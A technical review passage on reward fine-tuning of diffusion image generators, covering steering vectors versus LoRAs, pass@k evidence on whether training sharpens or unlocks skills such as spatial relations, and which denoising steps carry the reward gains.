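Most other fixed changes do much worse than steering vectors at the block outputs. Meral and colleagues tried four on SD3.5-M, where a comparable set of steering vectors gained 1.43 in PickScore and 0.324 in OCR accuracy. Adding a fitted constant to the signal that carries the noise level and a summary of the prompt to each block gained 0.42 in PickScore and 0.032 in OCR accuracy. Fitted scaling factors on the blocks' outputs gained 0.26 and 0.027. Appending quality words to every PickScore prompt gained 0.06, and appending "with clear, legible text" to every OCR prompt gained 0.011. Raising the guidance scale to 7.5 gained 0.040 in OCR accuracy but lowered PickScore.

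An earlier paper, *MapReduce LoRA* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), put the fixed shift in the prompt. It trained separate Flow-GRPO LoRAs for three rewards, then tried to compress each into a single artificial word. It appended the word to every prompt and trained only the word's embedding, the vector that represents it, to fit the base model's predictions to images made by the tuned model. On SD3.5-M, the word raised GenEval from 0.68 to 0.76, which is 32% of the gain from the LoRA, which reached 0.93. PickScore rose from 21.784 to 22.052, against 23.359 for the LoRA (17% of the gain), and OCR accuracy rose from 0.601 to 0.623, against 0.934 (7%). Appending the word ten times helped little, with OCR accuracy reaching 0.630 and PickScore falling slightly.

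Chen and colleagues found this control much less stable on FLUX.1-dev, which they attribute to the model's joint processing of text and image tokens. That can't be the whole explanation, because SD3.5-M also uses joint attention and steering vectors worked well on the FLUX.1-dev PickScore model that the same group released. A more likely reason for the word's limited effect is that it enters only at the input, whereas steering vectors can act at every block and differ between early and late steps.

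### Does it help to let the change depend on the input?

Meral and colleagues tested whether a LoRA's dependence on its input helps. They gave a LoRA exactly as many trainable parameters as the vectors and fitted it to the same tuned models, with the same loss, cached images and number of updates. On the image models, the LoRA had rank 2 and acted only on the output of the attention layers.

| Tuned model | Steering vectors | LoRA of the same size |
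|---|---|---|
| SD3.5-M, PickScore | 90.8% | 90.8% |
| SD3.5-M, OCR accuracy | 94.4% | 97.0% |
| SD3.5-M, GenEval | 95.9% | 93.4% |
| FLUX.1-dev, PickScore | 92.1% | 89.5% |
| FLUX.1-dev, HPSv2.1 | 99.2% | 97.4% |
| Wan2.1, HPSv3 | 111.9% | 69.7% |
| Wan2.2, puzzle score | 89.8% | 82.1% |

Only the Wan2.1 difference is statistically clear, and it favors the vectors. (The FLUX.1-dev shares differ slightly from those in the first table because this comparison used fewer prompts.) The test is fairly sensitive. On OCR accuracy, for instance, the interval rules out a LoRA advantage of more than about 6% of the gain. But the test did not include larger LoRAs. A rank-32 LoRA fitted in a similar way raised PickScore by 1.57 on a smaller set of prompts, compared with 1.47 for the vectors and 1.61 for the tuned model. Some of the change therefore seems easier to copy with more parameters or with a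 shift that depends on the input, but this comparison cannot separate the two effects.

Fixed vectors might also succeed for the trivial reason that reward training changed each layer mainly in one direction. A rank-1 LoRA computes b·(a·x), a fixed direction b with a strength a·x that varies with the input, so it is already close to a steering vector. ZhiW (2026) showed in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* that a weight edit devised by the language model GPT-6 Astra to improve a small language model's mathematics has the same form, pushing along one fixed direction with a strength that depends linearly on the current activations.

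As the previous section reported, cutting the reward-tuned LoRAs down to their main direction preserved less than half of the PickScore gain and less than two thirds of the OCR gain. If the trivial explanation were right, this should have preserved the gain. However, the researchers did not refit the LoRAs after cutting them, and a newly fitted LoRA of only rank 2 did as well as the vectors. The truncation shows that the public models do not concentrate their gain in one direction per layer, but a LoRA trained at rank 1 could still do well.

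Theory also doesn't guarantee that a fixed shift will work. *Steering as Implicit Low-Rank Finetuning* analyzes a simplified attention layer and proves that a rank-one change to the value or output weights shifts every token along the same direction, whatever the data. A rank-one change to the query or key weights alters which tokens attend to which, so the direction of the resulting shift depends on the context. A fixed shift cannot directly copy this effect, and when the researchers trained all the attention weights together, the query and key changes contributed meaningfully to the result. If a fixed shift does reproduce the gain, either the query and key changes contributed little to it or the frozen layers supply the dependence on context in some other way.

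### Training only the vectors

Fitted vectors are made to match a model that reward training has already improved, so they don't show whether the training could have found that improvement without updating the model's weights. To test this, Meral and colleagues ran Flow-GRPO on SD3.5-M with every original weight frozen, training only the steering vectors, which started at zero. The training used the reward, not the tuned model. It took 1,300 updates for PickScore and 1,500 for OCR accuracy, with 576 pictures per update.

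The trained vectors reached 103.6% of the PickScore model's gain and 104.6% of the OCR model's, with both intervals entirely above 100%. In SD3.5-M, at least, the few percent of the gain that fitted vectors miss must therefore come from the fitting procedure, not from a limit on what constant vectors can do. The small surplus over 100% is less informative, because it comes from comparing new training runs with public checkpoints that may not be the best a LoRA could reach, and methods newer than Flow-GRPO already obtain higher scores. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2025) had earlier trained only vectors in language models, with a reward for correct mathematics, and matched or nearly matched full reward training.

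Since a reward can rise without the pictures improving, the researchers also asked 25 people to compare pairs of pictures for 50 test prompts.

| Vectors | Preferred to the base model | Preferred to the tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| PickScore, fitted | 64% | 51% |
| PickScore, trained on the reward | 62% | 52% |
| OCR, fitted | 60% | 50% |
| OCR, trained on the reward | 65% | 52% |

People clearly preferred the vectors' images to the base model's in every case, but no comparison with the tuned models showed a clear preference. Each figure rests on about 500 judgments, so the study could easily have missed a true preference of 54% either way. It covers only one base model and two rewards, but its results make it unlikely that the vectors get their scores with images that people find noticeably worse than the LoRA's.

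### Teaching the model a new subject

If fixed vectors could imitate any useful fine-tuning, their success would show little about rewards. Meral and colleagues looked for a counterexample in DreamBooth, which uses ordinary supervised training on a few pictures to teach a generator a particular subject and link it to a trigger word.

To get subjects that could not have been in the base model's training data, they had one image generator draw portraits of six people from written descriptions and another redraw each person in nine further scenes. They then trained a DreamBooth LoRA of FLUX.1-dev on the ten pictures of each person and fitted steering vectors to it. They used a face-recognition network to measure how closely new pictures resembled the originals. Across the six people, the vectors recovered 68% to 83% of the gain in resemblance. A LoRA of the same size recovered 81% to 91%, beating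 the vectors by 8 to 14 points for every person.

The gap looks larger in the images than in the percentages. With the vectors, FLUX.1-dev tends to draw a person with the right general appearance who is recognizably someone else. Results were similar for four public DreamBooth models of toys and characters, where the vectors recovered 73% to 95% of the gain in similarity and the same-size LoRA recovered 94% to 100%. The vectors reproduced the coarse look of a cat toy but missed its painted face, and they left the thorns off a cactus character.

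Meral and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning on a new subject needs more than a constant shift, and that reward fine-tuning does not. But their comparison changes both the training method and whether the base model already has the material. They did not use a reward to teach a new face, or supervised training to improve legibility. Language models offer some evidence that the material matters more, because a constant shift can sometimes come close to full supervised fine-tuning. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* used supervised training to fit one fixed vector per layer for six question-answering and reasoning tasks. Averaged over the tasks, accuracy was 1.7 to 4.7 points below full fine-tuning, depending on the model. The gap ranged from almost nothing on some common-sense questions to 11.8 points for one model on long nested list operations.

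### Sufficient, but perhaps not what the tuned model does

Meral and colleagues do not claim that the tuned models need such a shift to reach their scores, or that reward training makes a low-rank change to the weights. The vectors are small, but they are not a compressed copy of the weight update, and they worked equally well for DanceGRPO's full fine-tune, which had no rank limit. An update can be large and complicated even if the part that affects the reward is easy to replace.

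They hypothesize more broadly that policy-gradient training mainly steers a generator toward what it can already compute. They leave open whether more complicated, input-dependent changes would be useless for these rewards or whether current training methods fail to learn them. Preference training and reward backpropagation remain untested and could differ, because a policy gradient can only make more likely the kinds of pictures that the model itself produced during training. Diffusion-DPO can learn from pairs of pictures made by other models or by people, and some of those pictures may contain things the base model cannot draw, as in DreamBooth. Backpropagation follows the reward's gradient, which may point toward pictures that the model would never have sampled.

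## Whether the tuned model can do anything new

For most prompts, some starting noises lead the base model to a correct picture and others don't. Reward tuning could simply make the successes more common, in which case a user could do as well by generating many pictures with the base model and keeping the best. *All Seeds Are Not Equal* (2024) found that some starting noises reliably gave accurate layouts. Fine-tuning each model on its own pictures from those noises improved spatial composition by 60.7% for Stable Diffusion and 21.1% for another generator, PixArt-α.

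Zhang and Liu tested whether selection also explains what Flow-GRPO does to SD3.5-M. They gave the base model and the public GenEval-tuned model the same 553 GenEval prompts, none of which was in the training set, and the same 32 starting noises for each prompt.

### Counting successes in many attempts

Their measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k pictures for a prompt is correct. If m of n pictures are correct, the estimate is

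pass@k = 1 − C(n − m, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Suppose one of four pictures is correct and k is 2. There are six possible pairs, and three of them contain only failures, so pass@2 is 1 − 3/6 = 0.5. The more obvious formula, 1 − (1 − m/n)ᵏ, gives 0.44. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) showed that it is too low on average, whereas the formula with combinations is unbiased.

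Zhang and Liu count a picture as correct only if the detector finds exactly the requested number of each object. GenEval's official rule usually allows extras. The stricter rule lowers the base model's score from 0.64 to 0.51 and the tuned model's from 0.94 to 0.91.

They then measure how many base pictures it takes to match one tuned picture, which is the smallest k at which the base model's pass@k reaches the tuned model's pass@1. A skill is "sharpened" if 32 or fewer base pictures are enough and pass@32 rises by at most 0.02. It is "unlocked" if 32 are not enough, and "mixed" in all other cases.

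| Skill | pass@1, base | pass@1, tuned | pass@32, base | pass@32, tuned | Base pictures to match one tuned picture | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 0.84 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4 | Sharpened |
| Two objects | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 10 | Sharpened |
| Counting | 0.55 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 8 | Sharpened |
| Colours | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 5 | Sharpened |
| Attribute binding | 0.37 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 8 | Mixed |
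| Spatial relations | 0.16 | 0.94 | 0.69 | 1.00 | More than 32 | Unlocked |

Attribute binding means giving each of two objects its own colour. On the four sharpened skills, the base model already solved 347 of 353 prompts at least once, so only six prompts were left for training to make newly solvable. The results on these skills show how many extra samples the gain is equivalent to, but they don't establish that reward training can only sharpen such skills.

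A user could get most of the improvement without training, except on spatial relations. Using the same detector to pick the best of eight pictures from the base model would recover 90% of the gain on the other five skills, but only 41% on spatial relations. This comparison assumes the detector is correct in both cases, and no people judged the pictures.

Some failures remained after training. Both models draw "a purple bear" as a toy, which the detector classifies as a teddy bear, and both draw "a brown orange" in orange instead of brown.

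### Spatial relations

The base model failed all 32 attempts at 31 of the 100 relation prompts, including ordinary ones such as "a cup left of an umbrella". The tuned model solved all 31, with a mean success rate of 0.93.

The base model's main difficulty with these prompts is arranging the objects. For "a dog right of a tie", it usually draws a dog wearing a tie. The detector found both objects in 30 of 32 pictures and the requested layout in none. Zhang and Liu generated 128 pictures with the base model for each of the 31 prompts. They found both objects in 28% of the pictures, and only 5% of those had the right arrangement. When the tuned model drew both objects, it arranged them correctly 98% of the time.

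The longer run also shows that the base model could already solve most of the 31 "unlocked" prompts, since it solved 20 of them at least once in 128 attempts. It never solved the other 11, but its true success rate on each could still be as high as 2.3%. Over all 100 relation prompts, the base model's pass@128 was 0.89, below the 0.94 that the tuned model reached with a single picture.

Better evidence against pure selection comes from comparing prompts that the base model found hard with those it found easier.

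| Base successes in 32 | Tuned success rate, relations | Tuned success rate, other skills |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| 1–2 | 0.91 | 0.44 |
| 3–8 | 0.97 | 0.82 |
| 9–16 | 0.95 | 0.93 |

If training had only made existing successes more frequent, prompts that succeeded more often before training should also have succeeded more often afterward. They did for the other skills, but for relations the starting success rate made little difference.

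### Text rendering and a scaled-down update

The public model tuned on OCR accuracy shows both effects in a single skill, rendering text. Zhang and Liu tested it on 200 prompts, each with a quoted string to render, and counted a picture as correct only if OCR software read back the whole string. Pass@1 rose from 0.19 to 0.64. The base model needs 12 pictures per prompt to reach that rate. Pass@32 also rose, from 0.79 to 0.97, and the tuned model rendered 37 of the 42 strings that the base model had failed to render in 32 pictures.

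Pass@32 rose by 0.11 for strings of up to 13 characters and by 0.26 for those of 17 or more. Longer strings left more room to improve because the base model failed on more of them. But the tuned model's mean success rate was only 0.35 on the 42 strings the base model had not solved, and its success rate rose with the base model's, as it did on most GenEval skills. Neither model ever rendered "subsequently" correctly.

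Zhang and Liu also multiplied the GenEval LoRA by factors between 0 and 1, which gives models partway between the base and tuned ones without further training.

| LoRA strength | Relations, pass@1 | Relations, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.96 |
| 0.75 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

At half strength, the model solves nearly every relation prompt at least once in 16 attempts, although it still fails on about two pictures in five. Pass@16 would rise before pass@1 whenever success rates increase, so the order isn't informative. Success on relations grows steadily along a single direction in weight space, which is the useful finding. On the four sharpened skills, pass@16 changed by at most 0.05 over the whole range of strengths.

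### How one training run could do both

Zhang and Liu attribute sharpening to the way Flow-GRPO compares images within a group generated from the same prompt, which means the model can only learn from differences that appear in that group. If a prompt's success rate is p, a group of 24 images contains no success with probability (1 − p)²⁴. That probability is 1.5% when the success rate is 16%, but 79% when it is 1%.

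The GenEval reward gives partial credit, so the model can still learn from a group of images with no successes. On a relation prompt, an image with both objects present but wrongly arranged scores 0.75, and one with an object missing scores about a third. From such a group, the model therefore learns to draw both objects but not where to put them.

The explanation for unlocking is that all prompts share the same weights. To a first approximation, a training step on prompt c changes the log-probability of a sampling path τ′ for another prompt by

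η · ∇log π(τ′) · ∇J(c)

Here η is the learning rate, π(τ′) is the path's probability, J(c) is the training objective on prompt c, and both gradients are taken with respect to the weights. If the two gradients point in similar directions, improving the model on one prompt also makes that path more likely on the other. Suppose the base model often fails to follow the word "left". Successes on "a cup left of a bench" would then help with "a bed left of a kite", even if the model had never drawn the second scene correctly. No similar transfer would correct the model's failure on "a purple bear", because that failure comes from how it processes one word.

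On this account, unlocking requires that many prompts share a weakness, that the model succeeds on some of them, and that training includes enough of them. Relations meet all three conditions, and they made up 41% of the training samples. But Zhang and Liu did not measure whether the gradients line up. Relations had both the largest share of the training data and the most room for improvement, and the public models aren't enough to tell which of these mattered.

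### Objects the model never practised

If training had repaired a general failure to follow the word "left", the model should immediately follow it for objects that never appeared in training. To test this, Zhang and Liu trained their own LoRAs on prompts built from 60 of GenEval's 80 object classes and held out the other 20. A short run on all skills, with 14,000 pictures, improved results about as much as drawing one extra picture from the base model. Nearly all of the gain was on prompts that the base model could already solve.

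A longer run used only relation prompts. The table shows its progress and compares it with the public model, which was trained on all 80 classes. "Unsolved" prompts are those the base model failed in all 32 attempts.

| Pictures used in training | pass@1, both objects practised | pass@1, both held out | Success on unsolved prompts, both practised | Success on unsolved prompts, both held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
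| 0 (base) | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0 | 0 |
| 26,000 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| 44,000 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| 64,000 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| 78,000 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.14 |
| 95,000 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Public model | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.78 |

Sharpening came first and helped practised and held-out objects equally, while unlocking came later and was much stronger for practised objects. Prompts with practised objects reached 0.53 after 78,000 pictures, whether or not those exact prompts had been in the training set. So the relation seems to be learned partly object by object, at least early on. The evidence comes from one training run, with only 13 unsolved prompts in the practised group and 17 in the held-out group.

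Other results suggest that the gap can narrow considerably. Liu and colleagues also trained SD3.5-M on 60 classes and tested it on 20 unseen ones, where its position score rose from 0.26 to 0.84. *dFlowGRPO* (2026) applied a related method to FUDOKI, a discrete-token image generator, and its position score on unseen classes rose from 0.32 to 0.71. Neither test measured pass@k. But in Zhang and Liu's data, the base model solved only 65% of relation prompts with two held-out objects when given 32 tries at each. It would be hard for a tuned model to average 0.84 without solving some of the other 35%, although Liu and colleagues used different prompts and probably a more lenient scoring rule.

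The network's design does not seem to be the obstacle. Wang, Fan and Pan (2026), in *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers*, trained small diffusion transformers from scratch on scenes with two objects, and all of them learned to place the objects almost perfectly. With random word embeddings, one attention head read the relation and another read the objects' attributes. With the pretrained text encoder T5, which SD3.5-M also uses, the network read both from a single text token. If SD3.5-M does the same, corrections to a relation may be hard to separate from the objects involved, which would fit the slow transfer in Zhang and Liu's run.

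### A fixed shift on prompts the base model fails

Meral and colleagues hypothesize that reward training steers a model toward what it can already compute, which might seem to conflict with unlocking. Their steering vectors could have reached a high average score by working on prompts that the base model often solves, while failing on the rest.

Meral and colleagues tested this with four starting noises per GenEval prompt. For each noise, they selected the prompts that the base model had failed with the other three, 146 prompts in all, and scored the models only on the remaining noise. This avoids selecting and scoring on the same images, which would have understated the base model's ability. The base model succeeded 14.9% of the time. The tuned model's success rate was 64.1 percentage points higher, and the vectors recovered 97.7% of that gain.

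On GenEval, the tuned model solved 641 combinations of prompt and starting noise that the base model failed, and the fitted vectors solved 91.4% of these. The tuned model solved 93.3% with a different starting noise for the same prompts. Vectors made by averaging activation differences solved only 30.1%. For text rendering, the fitted vectors solved 75.3% of 1,382 such combinations, slightly more than the 71.6% that the tuned model solved with a new starting noise.

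A success rate of 14.9% is still far higher than on Zhang and Liu's unsolved relation prompts, for which Meral and colleagues give no separate figures. The two papers used the same public model and the same 553 prompts, so together they allow a rough lower bound on how often the vectors solve these prompts. Under the official GenEval rule, the base model never solved 24 relation prompts in 32 attempts, and the tuned model solved them 96% of the time. With four starting noises each, these prompts should account for about 92 of the 641 combinations. The vectors missed about 55 of the 641. Even if every miss fell on these 24 prompts, the vectors would have solved about 40% of the 92. A fixed shift therefore almost certainly lets the model solve some relation prompts, and probably most of them.

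### Why both findings can be true

Pass@k measures what the base model generates when it processes the prompt as usual. A steering vector changes that processing, so it can bring out something the network computes but rarely uses.

A simple example shows how one constant can correct errors on opposite requests. Suppose a network places an object on the right when h + g·r is positive and on the left when it is negative. Here r is +1 if the prompt contains "right" and −1 if it contains "left", g is the weight the network gives to the prompt, and h is its left-right tendency for these objects, which varies with the starting noise. If g is 1 and h always lies between 2 and 4, the object ends up on the right for either prompt, however many images are sampled. A constant that raises g to 5 makes both placements correct. The strength of the old tendency then no longer matters, which would explain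 why the tuned model's success on relations hardly depends on the base model's.

In the real network, the same constant can have different effects on different prompts, because attention and normalization combine it with activations that depend on the prompt.

Small models trained on simple data show the same gap between what a network can produce and what it produces when prompted. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, trained diffusion models on large red, large blue and small red circles, then requested small blue ones. Adding or subtracting the internal components for colour and size produced correct pictures after about 6,000 training updates. Before then no method worked, so the intervention could not create an ability the network lacked. With ordinary prompts, some runs needed about 8,000 updates and others never succeeded. In a test on photographs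 of faces, the model did not learn to draw women with hats from a prompt alone within two million updates, but an internal intervention could make it draw them.

*Concept Reachability in Diffusion Models* (Aparicio Rodriguez, Miscouridou and Borovykh, 2025) reports similar results from adding a fitted constant vector to a frozen generator. This method often produced combinations of shapes and colours that prompts had failed to produce, but it worked poorly for features that the training captions never mentioned. However, the study fitted a separate vector for each combination, which is easier than finding one set of vectors that works for all GenEval prompts.

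Practised objects improved before held-out ones, which is hard to explain if a fixed shift is enough for relations, since training might then be expected to find that shift early and improve all objects together. The LoRA may first learn corrections for particular objects and only later a change that works for most of them. Alternatively, a constant shift may itself help some objects more than others. Fitting steering vectors to Zhang and Liu's partly trained models would help decide between these explanations. If the vectors recovered the gain on practised objects but improved held-out ones just as much, the object-specific part of the training effect would have to come from changes that depend on the input.

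## Which denoising steps carry the gain

In two reward-tuned versions of SD3.5-M, the first half of sampling accounts for most of the gain, about 90% for the model tuned on OCR accuracy and 74% for the one tuned on PickScore. This is less surprising given that an untuned model also determines most of the image early. Studies that train on only some of the steps seem to disagree with this result and with one another, mainly because the best steps to train on are not necessarily the steps where the trained model behaves differently from the untuned one.

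### When an untuned model settles the picture

In *CAST*, Yu and Lu (2026) decoded the velocity's estimate of the finished picture at every step for three untuned models. They compared each estimate with the prompt using CLIP, a network that scores how well a picture matches a text. The score rose steeply, then levelled off after 11% of denoising in SD3.5-Large, 14% in Qwen-Image-2512 and 21% in FLUX.2-dev. By then the estimates showed the main objects and their arrangement. CLIP measures this match only coarsely, so a level score means that the main content is fixed, but lettering and small objects may still change.

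Spatial relations, counts and attributes also seem to be fixed at different denoising steps. Yu and Lu generated 64 pictures with FLUX.2-dev for each of ten difficult prompts, then compared the outputs of its attention heads between correct and incorrect pictures at steps 3, 7, 14 and 21. For spatial relations, the difference was largest at step 3 and then faded. For counts, it was clearest at step 7, and for attributes such as colour, it was broad from step 7 onward. These are correlations from ten prompts, but they suggest that the positions of objects are fixed slightly before their number.

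Anil, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping*, measured more directly when during denoising a picture's score is settled. They used Stable Diffusion 2, an older model that is not a diffusion transformer, and scored pictures with VQAScore, which rates how well a picture matches its prompt. They stopped denoising partway, finished the picture several times with fresh noise, and calculated how much the final scores varied.

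| Steps completed | Remaining variance in the final score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0193 |
| 25% | 0.0080 |
| 50% | 0.0039 |
| 75% | 0.0019 |

On average, this variance can only fall, because a later latent contains more information about the result. The size of each drop shows how much of the score the steps in between determined. The first quarter of the steps accounts for 59% of the variance, the second for 21%, and the last two quarters for about 10% each.

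Not every generator works this way. In a model that generates molecules, scored 1 if stable and 0 if unstable, the variance barely changed over the first half of denoising, from 0.1341 to 0.1312, then fell to 0.0848 by the three-quarter mark.

### Turning the steering vectors on for half the steps

Meral and colleagues use separate steering vectors for the two halves of sampling, so they could add the vectors in one half and run the unmodified base model in the other. They did this for the OCR and PickScore versions of SD3.5-M, both trained with Flow-GRPO.

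| | OCR gain | Share | PickScore gain | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned model | 0.344 | 100% | 1.560 | 100% |
| Vectors at all steps | 0.325 | 94% | 1.416 | 91% |
| Vectors at early steps only | 0.309 | 90% | 1.155 | 74% |
| Vectors at late steps only | 0.044 | 13% | 0.244 | 16% |

"Half" here means half of the 40 steps, not half of the noise. SD3.5-M uses a shifted schedule, which spends extra steps on very noisy latents. If u falls evenly from 1 to 0 during sampling, the noise level is

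t = 3u ÷ (1 + 2u)

Halfway through, u is 0.5 and t is 0.75, so the first 20 steps remove only a quarter of the noise and the last 20 remove the rest. Late steps are therefore three times as long as early ones on average, and the same change in velocity would move the latent three times as far in a late step. The early vectors still produce five to seven times the gain of the late ones.

For PickScore, the two halves contribute almost independently, since their separate gains add up to 1.399 and the full set gains 1.416. For OCR, the separate gains add up to 0.353, more than the full set's 0.325. When the early vectors are already applied, adding the late ones raises the OCR score by only 0.016. The late vectors may mostly fix words that the early vectors would have got right anyway, although the difference is small compared with the uncertainty in these scores.

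Meral and colleagues also fitted a much smaller set of vectors that acts only on text tokens, in the conditional pass of the early steps. This set has 35,328 parameters and raised OCR accuracy by 0.308 and PickScore by 1.150, almost the same gains as all the early vectors together.

The vectors miss 9% of the PickScore gain, and the tuned model could still be producing that part late in sampling. The researchers did not split the GenEval model or either FLUX.1-dev model this way.

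### Why one set of vectors is nearly enough

Although early steps matter much more than late ones, the two halves don't need separate vectors. On a smaller set of PickScore prompts, where the tuned model gained 1.61, one set of vectors for all 40 steps gained 1.46, two sets gained 1.47 and four gained 1.45. These differences mean little, because each figure comes from a single fit and the fits ran for different numbers of updates.

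The comparison shows that the vectors do not have to differ between early and late steps, but not that they are equally useful at both. A single set can produce most of its gain in the early steps and remain applied in the later ones without doing much harm.

The tuned model's own activations do change differently at different sampling steps. For the PickScore model, the average change over the first five steps was almost unrelated to the average change over the last five, with a cosine similarity of only 0.09. But the shift between them is gradual. Across the six image models, averaging the change over each half of sampling preserved 83% to 94% of the squared size preserved by averaging over eight shorter segments. If the changes at different steps had been unrelated, the figure would have been about 25%.

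The frozen network probably makes up for some of the remaining mismatch, because it combines the same vector with different activations and a different noise-level signal at each step.

### Switching the tuned weights on and off

Anil and colleagues ran a similar test with actual weights. Their training method belongs to none of the three families described earlier. For each prompt, the base model generates a batch of pictures, and ordinary supervised training teaches the model to produce more like those with the highest reward. Their variant, P-GRAFT, trains on the partly denoised latents that led to those pictures rather than on the finished pictures, so it covers only the steps up to that point. During sampling, the tuned model handles those early steps and the base model finishes the picture. The update is a LoRA, so switching to the base model only requires turning it off.

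They also tried the reverse, running the base model first and a tuned model afterward. The results below are for Stable Diffusion 2 on 1,600 prompts, with training on the best of 100 pictures for each prompt. VQAScore is on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Steps with the tuned weights | VQAScore | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.32 | 0% |
| First quarter | 68.89 | 53% |
| First half | 70.97 | 95% |
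| First three quarters | 71.79 | 112% |
| Last quarter | 67.05 | 15% |
| Last half | 68.05 | 35% |
| Last three quarters | 70.20 | 80% |
| All | 71.20 | 100% |

The early half again matters far more than the late half. The two shares add up to 130%, so late steps can supply some of the same improvement if the earlier steps are unchanged. Each "first" row comes from a model trained only for that range, so the rows do not divide up the gain of a single finished model. The shares also depend on how selective the training was. When training used the best 25 of 100 pictures instead of the single best, using the tuned weights only in the first quarter of sampling produced 92% of the gain.

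Using the base model for the last quarter of denoising worked better than using the tuned weights throughout, under every selection rule tested both ways. Anil and colleagues explain this as a trade-off. Late latents predict the final score better, so they give a less noisy training signal. But their distribution is more complicated and harder to learn, whereas very noisy latents look much like plain Gaussian noise whatever the reward. The best point to switch back to the base model is therefore somewhere in between.

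Results from the molecule generator support this account. Half of its steps have almost no effect on whether a molecule is stable, and using tuned weights in that half gave no benefit. 90.46% of molecules were stable, compared with 90.50% for the base model. Using tuned weights for three quarters of the steps raised the figure to 92.61%. Using them at every step gave only 90.76%, even though that model's training used nine times as many rounds of sampling.

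### Training on only some of the steps

A policy gradient gives every denoising step the same credit, and many researchers have tried to improve on this. *ExploreNet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) sorts the follow-ups to Flow-GRPO into methods that change which steps explore, how much noise each step adds, and how the reward is divided among the steps. Most of these methods raise the final score, but they differ in which steps they prioritize.

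Yan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Less, Achieve More*, argue against training on the earliest or latest sampling steps. They say that the picture is too chaotic early on for the final reward to be very informative about any one step, and that late in sampling the reward has stopped rising and further training only overfits details. Their add-on, AdaScope, estimates the finished picture at each step. It starts training once the estimate's CLIP score is changing steadily, and stops once the estimate's reward is also changing steadily. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the average training window ran from step 5.3 to step 31.8.

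With DDPO as the training method, AdaScope cut the time needed to reach a PickScore of 22 from 13.2 hours to 5.4. With three other methods, it saved 43% to 52% of the time. Much of the saving comes from training on fewer steps per batch, which cut the time per batch from 4.55 minutes to 2.65 for DDPO. Dividing total time by time per batch shows that DDPO also needed about 30% fewer batches, so the remaining steps gave a better signal on average. According to the supplement to *Do Less, Achieve More*, AdaScope also beat other training methods on SD3.5 with PickScore and OCR accuracy as rewards.

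AdaScope's ablations don't show whether skipping the early steps or the late steps helped. Its adaptive window outperformed a fixed window with the same average position and windows whose start or end varied by up to five steps. But none of these alternatives trained only on the early steps or only on the late ones, so the benefit could come mainly from dropping the late steps.

The same group took a different approach in Stage-Guided Per-Step Optimization, or SGPO. Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Explore or Converge?*, divide sampling into three stages and give each its own objective. In the early stage, the model earns a reward for moving away from its starting noise:

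r = λ·‖x(current) − x(start)‖²

In SGPO, the weight λ grows as the latent becomes less noisy. The preference reward applies only in the middle stage, together with a term that encourages variety, and the late stage encourages stable convergence. The reported average improvements are 26.7% in reward scores and 36.7% in convergence speed. Because SGPO changes the objective in all three stages at once, we can't tell from these averages how much each stage contributed.

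Yu and Lu looked at much the same CLIP curve as AdaScope but made nearly the opposite choice. They train before the curve levels off, reasoning that the layout can still change then. With 50 steps, this range covers the first 11 for FLUX.2-dev and steps 1 to 6, counting from 0, for Qwen-Image-2512. For each training image, they add exploration noise at only two adjacent steps within the range, and the model learns from those two.

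CAST also scores every object, count, attribute and relation in a prompt separately, and directs the update to the part of the picture that each score concerns. On GenEval 2, a harder successor to GenEval, it raised FLUX.2-dev from 83.16 to 85.95 and Qwen-Image-2512 from 78.02 to 80.81. Flow-GRPO with the same scores combined into one reward reached 84.54 and 79.59. Both methods trained in the same early window, so timing doesn't explain CAST's advantage, which comes from how it uses the reward. Still, two steps at a time, all from the first fifth of sampling, were enough to improve both models.

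MixGRPO's results on FLUX.1-dev, described earlier, fit neither position neatly, since the better choice of steps depended on the scorer.

### Why the trained steps need not be the ones that change

DRaFT, a backpropagation method, was most efficient when it trained through only the last denoising step. The reward rose quickly, which adds to the puzzle because the image is almost finished by then, and a change confined to that step could do little more than retouch it.

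The explanation lies in the shared weights. Suppose a small change Δθ in the weights changes the velocity at step t by J(t)·Δθ, where J(t) describes how the output at that step responds to the weights. Let g(t) be the direction in which a change in that velocity raises the reward fastest. Training on a single step s then changes the weights by η·J(s)ᵀg(s), where η is the learning rate. To a first approximation, the reward rises by

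η · Σₜ g(t)ᵀ J(t) J(s)ᵀ g(s)

The sum covers every step t at which the model runs, even though training used only step s. Step t contributes a lot if the reward is sensitive to the velocity at t and the weight changes that help at s also help at t.

For example, suppose one unit of change in velocity raises the reward by 10 at an early step but only by 1 at a late step. Training only on the late step changes the velocity by one unit there and by half a unit at the early step. The reward rises by 1 + 5 = 6, and five sixths of that gain comes from the early step, which was not trained.

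Something similar probably happens in DRaFT, with most of the gain coming from earlier steps that the update affects through the shared weights. Switching its LoRA off for part of sampling would test this directly. The update can't have exactly the same effect at every step, because the same weights act on different activations. In the PickScore model, for example, one update makes nearly unrelated changes at the start and end of sampling.

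AdaScope and CAST can therefore both succeed, since training on the middle steps also changes the opening ones, and training on the opening steps also changes the rest. How well a method trains depends on how clearly the reward reflects the effect of the chosen steps, how much those steps vary the images within a group, and how well what the model learns there transfers to other steps. None of these factors shows which steps raise the finished model's reward. Of the experiments here, only those with steering vectors and P-GRAFT restrict the change to certain steps during sampling, and both suggest that the gain comes from the early steps.

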